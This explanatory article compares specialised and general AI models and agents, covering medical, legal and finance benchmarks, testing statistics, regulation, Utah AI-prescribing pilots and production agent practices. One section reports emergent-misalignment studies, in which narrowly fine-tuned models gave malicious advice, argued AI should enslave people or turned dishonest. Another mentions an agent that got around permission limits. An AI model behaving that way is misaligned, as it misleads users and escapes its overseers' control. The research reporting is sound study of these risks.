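The General AgentBench scores give a rough estimate of how accurate the dispatcher would have to be. The domain setting shows how a group of specialised agents would perform if every request reached the right one. Suppose misdirected requests always fail and the dispatcher is equally accurate in every domain. GPT-5 scores 60.9 in the domain setting and about 47 with all the tools, so specialised agents built on it would beat the single agent if the dispatcher were right more than 77 per cent of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69 per cent would be enough.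 For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the dispatcher would have to be almost perfect, because the model's score drops so little when it has all the tools.

Every task in this estimate belongs to one domain, which favours specialised agents over a single general one. A request to refund a customer and correct the monthly accounts would need two specialised agents and a handover. If each agent does its half correctly 90 per cent of the time and the handover works 95 per cent of the time, the job succeeds 77 per cent of the time. A single agent would do better if it got each half right more than 88 per cent of the time.

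Dividing the tools among specialised agents would also have prevented the gains in web search, because those gains came from tools that a search agent would not have had.

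## Do specialised language models beat general ones at the specialist's own work?

The specialised agents in the last section could all run on one general model. A company can also specialise the model itself, and in 2023 several did. Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained BloombergGPT from scratch on a mixture of financial and general text. Google made Med-PaLM 2 by adapting one of its general models to medicine.

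General models were already about as good as specialised ones on medical exams. GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for medicine, scored 86.1 per cent on questions from the American medical licensing exam, against 86.5 for the specialised Med-PaLM 2, and beat it on two other medical tests. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compares these scores with those of current models. Qwen 3.5 9B, a general model small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware, now scores 91.9 on the same exam. In finance, *InvestPhilBench* (2026) concludes from earlier work that specialised training helps a lot with simple tasks, such as labelling news as good or bad, but doesn't close the gap to the best general models in complex reasoning.

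Training from scratch is expensive, so most newer specialised models start from a general model. Some developers fine-tune it on the field's text or on worked examples. Others connect it to a library of the field's documents, which it searches before answering.

### Specialists and the models they start from

Comparing a specialised model with a newer general one can confuse the effect of specialising with the effect of age. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on finding errors in financial documents. Dianjin-R1-7B, a finance model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B, did better than Qwen2.5-7B, with an F1 score of 15.8 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of a model's findings that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds.) Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of similar size, scored 40.0.

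Legal models show the same pattern. Two older Chinese legal models scored 0.37 and 0.45 in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75. On the twelve tasks in the *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), the best earlier legal model averaged 0.29, while the best general model averaged 0.61. A new model built for those tasks averaged 0.68, so a new specialist model can still beat general ones, at least on its developers' own test. *LexRubric* (2026) found that one small legal model, LegalOne-8B, beat several general ones, and suggests that the other legal models did worse largely because they were older. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) notes that specialised finance models often become obsolete soon after a new generation of general models comes out.

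A fairer test compares a specialist with the model it started from. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) did this with medical models appraising research articles, and found a statistically significant difference for only one pair. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), finance models as a group were slightly better at predicting how share prices reacted over one period and no better over another. One of them, Fino1-14B, did worse than Qwen2.5-14B in all five versions of the first task.

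Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, found clearer gains. They further trained three general models on 5.1 billion words of German medical text. The two models with about 7 billion parameters gained 6 to 7 points on German medical tests, and the one with 24 billion gained 3. The better of the small specialists averaged 65.3, below the 71.9 that the larger model scored before any medical training.

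### Doctors' questions

Two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about tools that many doctors already use. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared the specialised tool OpenEvidence with three general models that could search the web, using 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. For each question, a doctor in the relevant specialty compared two answers without knowing which systems had written them. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each system won minus the percentage it lost.

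| System | Accuracy | Usefulness for care | Quality of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

Answer length explains part of this. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, and its deficit in accuracy disappeared when its answer was longer. But OpenEvidence led on accuracy even when its answer was shorter. Its lead fell to 9.6 points when only ratings of "much better" counted as wins, so many of the differences were slight. The scores also don't show how often any system was wrong.

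The company behind OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 completed the survey. The researchers have no ties to the company, and they analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Doctors without an OpenEvidence account also preferred OpenEvidence's answers, but by a smaller margin than account holders did.

A team at NYU Langone Health found the opposite. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that three general models outperformed OpenEvidence and a rival tool, UpToDate Expert AI, on two public tests and on 100 real questions graded by doctors. OpenEvidence accused the team of hiding a conflict of interest, saying team members had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. The team stands by the study and says it made the disclosures the journal required. Reviewers of the study also objected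 that the general models' training data may have included the answers to the public tests.

The real questions are better evidence, and their origin may explain much of the disagreement. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU questions came from an organisation's own version of ChatGPT. Each study therefore took its questions from one kind of tool and found that kind of tool better. Doctors may ask the two kinds of tool different things. Adam Rodman, a physician who took part in neither study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Neither study measured patient outcomes.

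Multiple-choice exams can also make a specialist look better than it is. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical model, scored 92.0 per cent on the licensing exam. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked twelve models the questions from three tests without the answer choices. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent, and the two MedGemma models had the largest drops, of 40.0 and 37.6 points. Medical training may have taught them to rely on the choices. But on one set of clinical cases, the smaller MedGemma model lost about as much accuracy as the average model, so the evidence is mixed.

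### Legal research

Access to a field's documents can matter more than using a model specialised for that field. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) gave 200 research questions from American law firms to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product wrote them. ChatGPT was 80 per cent accurate, the same as the legal products' average. The legal products scored 6 points higher for citing relevant and valid sources, which Vals AI attributes to their private databases. ChatGPT cited better sources when a question needed the latest guidance, because it could search the open web.

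On the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, scores fell by an average of 14 points, but ChatGPT's did not. The accuracy figures cover only the questions a product answered, and two of the legal products returned nothing on seven occasions because of technical faults. A law firm would count those as failures. The legal products tested may have been stronger than the market as a whole, since sellers could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI.

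### Fixed formats and labels

Small fine-tuned models do best when a job has a fixed set of permitted answers. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tested relation extraction, in which a model reads a sentence and picks a label for how two things in it are connected, such as a person and their birthplace. A fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters averaged an F1 of 0.83 over seven tests, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66.

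The general models received the list of labels but no examples, and an answer counted only if it matched the correct label exactly. The small model had two examples in its prompt, but these don't explain its lead, because another small fine-tuned model scored 0.82 without any. The small model led because training on the task taught it how the people who wrote the test apply each label. Detailed written guidelines might have given the general models some of the same knowledge, but the study did not test this.

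Other studies fit this explanation. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), small fine-tuned models classified reports of political violence better than general models 100 to 6,000 times their size. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that fine-tuned models beat most general ones at labelling a text's genre and topic, where the right label depends on specific guidelines. Most general models did as well or better at judging whether a text was positive or negative. The shop's refund program would probably gain much more from fine-tuning if it had to sort requests into the shop's own 40 reason codes than if it only had to tell whether a customer was angry.

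A specialised model's lead can be small. Onit, which sells legal software, tested its own fine-tuned model, Olava Extract, on pulling 26 details, such as payment terms, out of contracts. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.842 for Olava Extract, against 0.820 for the best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test had 24 contracts and one run per model, so chance could account for the difference. The saving in cost, between 78 and 97 per cent, is much less likely to be due to chance.

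The best model for contracts also depends on which mistakes matter more. GPT-5.4 found 90 per cent of the details and Olava Extract 87 per cent, but 31 per cent of GPT-5.4's findings were wrong, compared with 19 per cent of Olava's. A lawyer checking for a hidden liability might prefer GPT-5.4, while a company filling a database without review would prefer Olava. Olava, too, depended on a leading general model, which Onit used to write its training examples.

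### Shortcuts and brittle prompts

A fine-tuned model can score well by learning a shortcut. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, tested models that sort Reddit posts by mental health condition. The best general model had an F1 of 0.846 for anxiety, and a fine-tuned model with 110 million parameters had 0.831. But 69 per cent of the anxiety posts contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. When the researchers deleted the names of conditions, scores fell by anywhere from 8.6 points for a general model to 25.4 points for a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters.

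An early-warning tool could be most helpful to people who have not yet named their problem. A developer who relied on the ordinary test would overestimate how well the tool would serve these people, and would overestimate that fine-tuned model more than the general one.

Fine-tuned models can also depend on the exact form of the prompt. One of Christou and Tsoumakas's models scored zero when its prompt contained no examples, because it wrote out its reasoning instead of a label. Another scored 0.28 because it used labels from the wrong list. Adding two examples to the prompt fixed both problems.

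The same study provides a modest test of the training claim by comparing small models trained on general text, literary text, or both. Even at this small size, the models trained on both scored only about two points lower in each field than those trained on that field alone.

### Stability and cost

RegGenome is a small model trained to classify financial regulations. In *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, a white paper published by Cambridge's business school, Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop report that it beat the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 16 points on rules against money laundering. A company may care more about getting the same answer every time than about a few points of accuracy, and they also report that leading general models gave different answers to identical questions up to 100 times as often as RegGenome did. Those models cost 80 times as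 much to run, according to the paper.

The white paper evaluates its authors' own model, so these figures need outside confirmation. They are also less impressive as absolute scores. The paper describes the 16 points as a relative gain of 38 per cent, which implies scores of about 58 for RegGenome and 42 for Gemini. On cryptocurrency rules, the same arithmetic gives about 50 and 29. A model with these scores may give the same answer every time, but that answer will often be wrong. Stability still has some value, because a reviewer can find a repeated error once and write a rule for it, whereas an intermittent error may escape a check.

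### When the most capable setup came last

*Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026), a World Economic Forum article by Rui Yang Teo, uses a small test to argue against buying the most capable model. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, working with a company that processes $75 billion in invoices a year, ran agents on 44 faulty invoices. The premium setup resolved 91 per cent without human help, a budget setup resolved 95 per cent, and a mid-priced one resolved them all.

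These percentages represent four, two and zero failures. If the premium and mid-priced setups were equally dependable and had four failures between them, all four would still occur in the same setup about 12 per cent of the time. The researchers also compared four setups, which makes a gap this large between the best and the worst more likely to arise by chance. Teo acknowledges that the sample is small.

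The setups failed only at spotting duplicate invoices, which meant weighing five competing rules at once. The most capable model hedged on borderline matches that a simpler one flagged. *ContractEval* (2025), a test of 19 models on contract review, similarly found that letting models reason at length before answering made them less correct, probably because they overcomplicated simple tasks. Both results are about how much a model deliberates, which an operator may be able to adjust with a setting. They don't show that a specialised model would have done better, because the invoice test compared different combinations of models, not invoice-trained models with general ones.

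### What narrow training can damage

Fine-tuning a model for one field can make it lose skills outside that field. The German medical models in Doll and colleagues' study became worse at following instructions. Blending each one with its original version restored some of this ability, but the blended models sometimes mixed languages and gave longer answers than necessary. Fine-tuning doesn't always cause such losses. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025), a paper by the developers of a finance model, reports that the model matched or beat general models of similar size in mathematics and science.

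Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on subjects outside that training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated questions or argued that AI should enslave people. This happened in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions that Betley and Tan's group had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Most of the effect disappeared when the group presented the same code as material for a security course, so the insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause it.

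One explanation is that a model learns from its training data what kind of author to imitate. If the data suggest someone careless or malicious, the model behaves that way in every context. A rival explanation is that training changes parts of the network that many behaviours share, and the bad conduct is a side effect.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested both explanations on one 14-billion-parameter model. It found a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and seemed to carry the bad character. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. Removing the pattern from the weight updates alone made almost no difference. These results favour the first explanation, at least for this model.

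Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the starting model's internal activity on a question helped predict how well the fine-tuned model would behave on that question. None of the training schedules they tried both taught the narrow task equally well and left the model clearly better behaved.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Adjusting its internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate only to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent. The exact rates deserve some caution because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports, such rates change substantially with the judge and the threshold, and a single rate can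 mix up misalignment with a general loss of ability. The paper also describes the cause of the misalignment as still unsettled.

The main danger for an ordinary specialist is bad training examples. Suppose the shop fine-tuned its refund program on old conversations in which staff misled customers to avoid paying refunds. The program might learn to be dishonest in general, and a test made only of refund requests could miss much of that dishonesty.

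### Do more capable models fail less predictably?

A general model that fails rarely but without warning may be harder to use than a weaker one that declines questions it can't answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). The later models got more answers right but still failed on some questions that people find easy. They also more often gave a plausible wrong answer where earlier models would often have avoided the question, and people checking the answers frequently missed the error.

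More capable models no longer generally guess more. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. In October and November 2026, it reported rates of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon is more capable than Argon and guesses more, but it guesses far less than Astra or Opus. A highly capable model evidently doesn't have to guess often, so the rate must depend partly on how developers train their models.

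A low guessing rate doesn't by itself mean fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest, giving about three wrong answers. Another model that answers only 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4 per cent of the rest also gives about three wrong answers, but it leaves 77 questions unanswered.

Specialised models can also benefit from declining to answer. In *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a test of questions about long medical histories, MedGemma 27B had the highest overall score of the medical models, largely because it declined questions that had no answer in the records. It did poorly on answerable questions that required combining evidence from several hospital stays.

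## Why is a broader system harder to test and certify?

Even if the office assistant handles refunds as reliably as the refund program, the shop has to spread its tests of the assistant over many more kinds of work, which leaves fewer tests for each. This accounts for much of the difficulty of testing a broader system.

### How many clean trials a promise needs

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After n clean trials, a tester can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate left satisfies

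(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n.

The shop therefore needs about 3,000 trials with no failures to promise that fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds go wrong. If one trial fails, the shop needs about 4,700 trials in total to make the same promise. The table shows what happens when the assistant has fifty tasks.

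| Promise, with 95 per cent confidence | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| One task fails less than once in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| The average over the usual mix of fifty tasks is below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Each of fifty tasks, taken singly, fails less than once in 1,000 | 150,000 |
| All fifty of those bounds hold at once | 345,000 |

The last figure is higher because each task tested adds another chance of a lucky run. If all fifty tasks failed slightly more than once in 1,000 trials, two or three would probably still get through 3,000 trials without a failure. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5 per cent, the shop can allow only a 0.1 per cent chance for each task. Putting 0.001 in place of 0.05 in the formula gives about 6,900 trials per task.

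A developer that can run only 3,000 trials across 50 tasks could test each task 60 times. Even if every trial succeeds, the developer can show only that each task's failure rate is below about 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The second row shows that some promises take no more testing when a system is broader. If the shop draws 3,000 requests at random from its real workload and the assistant handles them all, the average failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, however many tasks the workload contains. But the average could be this low even if one task fails often. The promise also stops applying if the mix of requests changes.

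*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to do this. Waymo's cars had driven almost that far by June 2026, but with many versions of the software. Showing this separately for each of the five cities in Waymo's figures would take 275 million miles without a death in each city.

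### What makes the burden heavier

A broader system is harder to test because its tasks can interfere with each other. Fifty tasks make 1,225 pairs, and 3,000 trials on each pair would add up to about 3.7 million trials. Most pairs probably never interact, but a tester has to work out which ones do. For example, Waymo's engineers would have had to test two tasks together, keeping clear of a school bus and standing still for it.

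Faults can also arise between parts that each seem to work. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Testing the search, the model and the technician separately might not reveal the fault.

Rare requests are also hard to test. If one request in 10,000 involves a gift bought with two vouchers, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 26 per cent chance of including one. Collecting 3,000 such requests would require sampling about 30 million. A tester can write artificial examples, but only of requests that somebody has thought of. The refund program gets odd requests too, but it can reject anything that doesn't fit its form, while staff expect a general assistant to try to handle them.

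Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence applies to the exact configuration tested, so a change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow means retesting whatever it affects. At 1,000 trials a day, the shop could retest refunds in three days, but retesting fifty tasks would take five months. If the supplier replaced the model every three months, each new model would arrive before the shop had finished retesting the previous one.

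### What makes it lighter

These totals assume that results on one task provide no evidence about any other, which is too pessimistic. If all fifty tasks use the same payment function, the shop can test that function once. But a fault in it would affect all fifty.

Evidence from one task can also apply to similar tasks. Thousands of correct refunds for lamps are good evidence that a system can handle refunds for kettles, and weaker evidence that it can draft contracts. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that some experts want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for doctors, who go through years of education and testing. Medical licensing relies on evidence carrying over, because a doctor's exams test only a small part of what the licence covers. This works partly because someone who answers hard questions can usually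 answer easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that this is less true of language models, so an exam of the same length supports a weaker conclusion about a model.

Checks that run while the system works can save many more trials. Suppose the shop wants fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests to end in a wrong refund. Testing this directly takes about 30,000 clean trials. The shop could instead show that the assistant proposes a wrong refund in fewer than 1 in 100 requests, and that a separate check misses fewer than 1 in 100 wrong refunds. About 370 clean trials of each would be enough if the assistant and the check make their mistakes independently.

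When the check is another language model, its failures are often not independent of the assistant's. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates the chance of a joint failure. Ordinary code, or a different model, is less likely to share the assistant's mistakes.

For some narrow properties, a formal proof can replace trials. An engineer could write a few lines of code that block any refund larger than the price of the order, then prove that the code works for every input. The proof would cover every task that issues refunds through that code, including requests nobody had thought of, but it wouldn't show that a customer deserved the refund.

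### Scope in the law

Regulators avoid part of the problem by judging a product for a stated use. American law regulates medical devices according to their intended use, which is the purpose the maker has for the product, as shown by its labels, advertising and other evidence. The ability to discuss a rash doesn't by itself make a chatbot a medical device, but if its maker markets it for diagnosing rashes, it may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The most common route to market is to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which requires the same intended use. A major change to the intended use requires a new application.

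The European Union's AI Act has a similar concept called "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system intended for ranking job applicants counts as high-risk, and its provider must meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

A general-purpose model has no single purpose to judge, so the Act gives its provider different duties. These include documenting the model, informing companies that build on it, and publishing a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Meeting these duties does not certify the model for a particular job. If the shop repurposed its office assistant to rank job applicants, it could take on the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider.

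The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Those for most high-risk uses were due to follow in August 2026, but during 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a delay to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety checks, such as lifts.

### Two prescribing pilots in Utah

On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the pilot covers mild to moderate acne and that clinicians handle any other kind of medication. Patients with severe or complex acne go to a doctor, according to Sunil.

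An earlier Utah pilot, by the company Doctronic, is broader in one respect, because its system renews existing prescriptions for any of the 192 drugs listed in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The details of Nolla's stages come from ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

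| | Nolla Health | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | New prescriptions for acne | Renewals only |
| Drugs | A short list of skin treatments | 192, from vitamin C to blood thinners |
| Doctors review every case before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later review | 10% a month, plus all side effects and referrals | 5–10% a month |

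In Nolla's first stage, two doctors independently approve each prescription. To move to the next stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95 per cent agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events.

If these stages produce no serious adverse event in 500 patients, the rule of three implies that the true rate is probably below 0.6 per cent, or about 1 in 170. That may be enough for a skin cream that doctors already know to be low-risk, but it would be poor evidence of safety for a drug that can kill. The agreement target is also loose for so few patients. If doctors disagreed with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10 per cent. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests may be good evidence of how well the system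 matches doctors' choices, but they can't show how new patients will react to the treatments.

Doctronic's list of drugs has the same problem as the fifty tasks. If 1,250 patients each renewed one drug and the requests were spread evenly, each drug would have only six or seven reviewed cases. Even if reviewers found no mistakes, they could only put an upper bound of about 35 to 39 per cent on each drug's failure rate. Real requests will be less even, and some drugs may have no reviewed cases.

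In Doctronic's favour, the system asks about the dose, side effects, allergies and other medicines whichever drug a patient takes, so evidence from one drug partly applies to others. Renewing a drug that a doctor chose is also easier than choosing one, so the two pilots differ in difficulty as well as breadth.

Early results from Doctronic's first stage also show how hard it is to measure mistakes. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the system's renewal decisions, and with 97 per cent after a second doctor's review. The rise suggests that some apparent errors were differences of opinion between doctors. Nobody had reported a safety incident. However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing.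 The state has since started an independent review.

Utah has also approved a narrower pilot by a company called Legion to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs that patients take long term. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98 per cent of the system's decisions on the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000. The state should learn more about each drug from the same number of reviews because Legion's list of drugs is shorter. Both of Doctronic's early figures would miss Legion's first target, though the two pilots may count agreement differently.

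Utah does use evidence from outside a pilot to judge whether a product will work. The application form in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* accepts earlier testing, the record of similar products, and FDA clearance.

Nolla's adviser hopes to extend the system to patients as young as 13, and sees promise in treating influenza and urinary infections. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) exempts only the services in Nolla's proposal from normal rules. To add these uses, the company would have to change the proposal, which requires written approval and the signatures of all parties. An ordinary office can give its agent a new duty without such approval, and possibly without anyone checking whether the old tests still apply.

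### Reliability profiles for agents

Banks face this problem with thousands of agents at once. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document that states what one deployed agent can do reliably and what evidence supports this. The proposal is a working draft from September 2026. A profile has to specify four things:

- how much the agent does without a person, on a five-step scale
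- its operating domain, including the use case, data, customers and country
- which actions it may and may not take, in twelve classes that range from reading records to moving money and creating other agents
- the controls around it, such as spending caps, approval steps and ways to undo a change

A profile for the refund program might allow it to issue refunds of up to £50 on British orders without human approval, within a daily spending limit. It might forbid the program to change a customer's bank details. A test could show any part of this profile to be false. For example, the claim about the program's operating domain is false if the program keeps working on a request outside that domain.

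Similarly, if logs show that staff approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. They propose occasionally inserting a wrong action to see whether reviewers catch it.

Profiles have three levels of evidence. At the lowest, a bank compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. At the next, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the highest, an independent assessor tests it. At the upper two levels, the bank can state that no critical control failed under the conditions tested. It also needs to give the number of trials, because it could make the same statement after 60 clean runs or 3,000.

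Two of the rules address breadth. An agent that fails a required safety test gets no profile, however high its average score, so success at easy tasks can't offset a dangerous failure. A profile also becomes void after certain changes, such as a new operating domain, a more consequential kind of action, or a new model that could behave differently. An agent whose duties change every week would need constant retesting, which gives a bank a reason to keep each agent's scope small and stable.

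Some agents are too broad for this kind of profile. The payments company Stripe has a platform that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and its teams continually create and change agents on it. Hsu and colleagues say a single profile for such a platform would be too broad to commit anyone to anything. They propose a separate profile that limits what any agent on the platform can do, with software to enforce the limit. Each agent would also have its own profile, which would depend on the platform's, and a breach of the platform's limit would void all of these profiles.

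The platform's profile covers only containment. If the shop tests its payment controls enough, it might be able to promise that its office assistant can never pay out more than £50 without approval, and still have little idea how often the assistant refunds the right customer.

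## How do companies get dependable work from general models?

Companies already commonly use the limits in a reliability profile, such as a list of permitted actions and a person to approve the risky ones. Most companies that deploy agents buy access to a general model and give it a narrow job, as with the shop's refund program.

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied how companies build such agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). They interviewed the teams behind 20 agents with real users, 14 in full production and six in pilots. The agents' jobs included processing insurance claims, answering staff questions and diagnosing software outages. The researchers also surveyed people who build agents and received 306 replies, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip any question, so some figures come from very few systems.

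| Practice | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 surveyed systems |
| Several models combined | 59% | 22 surveyed systems |
| People check whether the output is correct | 74% | 31 surveyed systems |
| Off-the-shelf model with no further training | 70% | 20 case studies |
| Closed model, whose weights the supplier keeps private | 85% | 20 case studies |
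| Main steps fixed in advance | 80% | 20 case studies |

The teams mostly adapted their models by writing instructions. They told the researchers that further training, or fine-tuning, takes a lot of work and has to be repeated when the underlying model changes. Fine-tuning was also uncommon among the more than 1,300 professionals who answered *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells agent software.

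### Fixing the steps in advance

One of the insurance agents always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each step, but it can't skip one or change the order. The fixed sequence prevents the skipped calls that were common in Naik and colleagues' tests.

But a fixed workflow can't handle a request its designers didn't expect. If the refund program always starts by looking up an order number, it can't help someone who received a broken lamp as a gift and has no number. The shop has to add another branch to the workflow or send the customer to an employee.

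Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely. That agent moves a company's code to a newer version of a data-processing system, working in an isolated copy where automatic tests can reject its mistakes. Few other jobs can be checked so quickly and easily.

Checking the work every few steps keeps errors from compounding. Suppose each step of the fifty-step office project has a 99 per cent success rate, and a person checks the work every ten steps and repairs every mistake. The project then always ends correctly, but it needs five checks, and the person finds nothing wrong in about nine out of ten checks.

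### Limiting what the agent can change

Six of the 20 teams gave their agents read-only access. For example, an agent that investigates outages writes a bug report and proposes a fix, but an engineer carries it out. A wrong diagnosis may waste the engineer's time, but the agent can't make the outage worse by itself. The company saves less labour this way because someone still has to do the final step.

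Other teams let their agents make changes under tighter conditions. Three had their agents work in a sandbox, a copy of the real system where mistakes do no harm. One put a layer of simplified functions between the agent and the company's live systems. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it but found this hard to enforce because the agent could get around the limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

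Read-only agents have since become much less common, at least among engineers who build with AI. For *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), Amplify Partners surveyed more than 1,000 such engineers in May and June with the software companies Notion and Vercel. Among teams using agents, 89 per cent let them change data, up from 52 per cent a year earlier. In Notion's breakdown, which is rounded slightly differently, 10 per cent of teams had read-only agents, 65 per cent let agents make changes with a person involved, and 25 per cent gave them full autonomy. Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, cautions that the two annual surveys had different respondents and don't represent the whole industry. Even so, a change this large suggests that Pan and colleagues' 2025 figures may already be out of date.

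### Fewer tools for each agent

A short tool list prevents some of the wrong choices that agents made in the tests with many tools, but it can also leave out a tool that would have helped.

*A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) describes a small case from a system that turns news articles into podcasts. One agent was supposed to use one tool to extract the text of a web page and then another to save a copy for later audits. It often called only one tool, called them in the wrong order or called neither, especially when the input was long. The engineers replaced it with two agents that had one tool each, and report that this eliminated the missed calls.

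The guide gives no count of failures before or after the change, so this is an anecdote. Even thirty runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about 10 per cent. The split also gave each agent fewer tools at the same time as it made the surrounding program, rather than the model, run the steps in order. The improvement may have come mostly from fixing the order, in which case a single agent with two tools might have worked just as well inside a fixed workflow.

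The same engineers went further with the last step, which submits the finished files to a shared code repository. At first, an agent did this through a connector that offered several tools, and it chose between them inconsistently. Giving it one purpose-built tool helped, but the model still had to fill in the details. Eventually they replaced the agent in this step with ordinary code, because the program already had the file name and destination and the step required no decisions from a model.

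### Sending work to different models and agents

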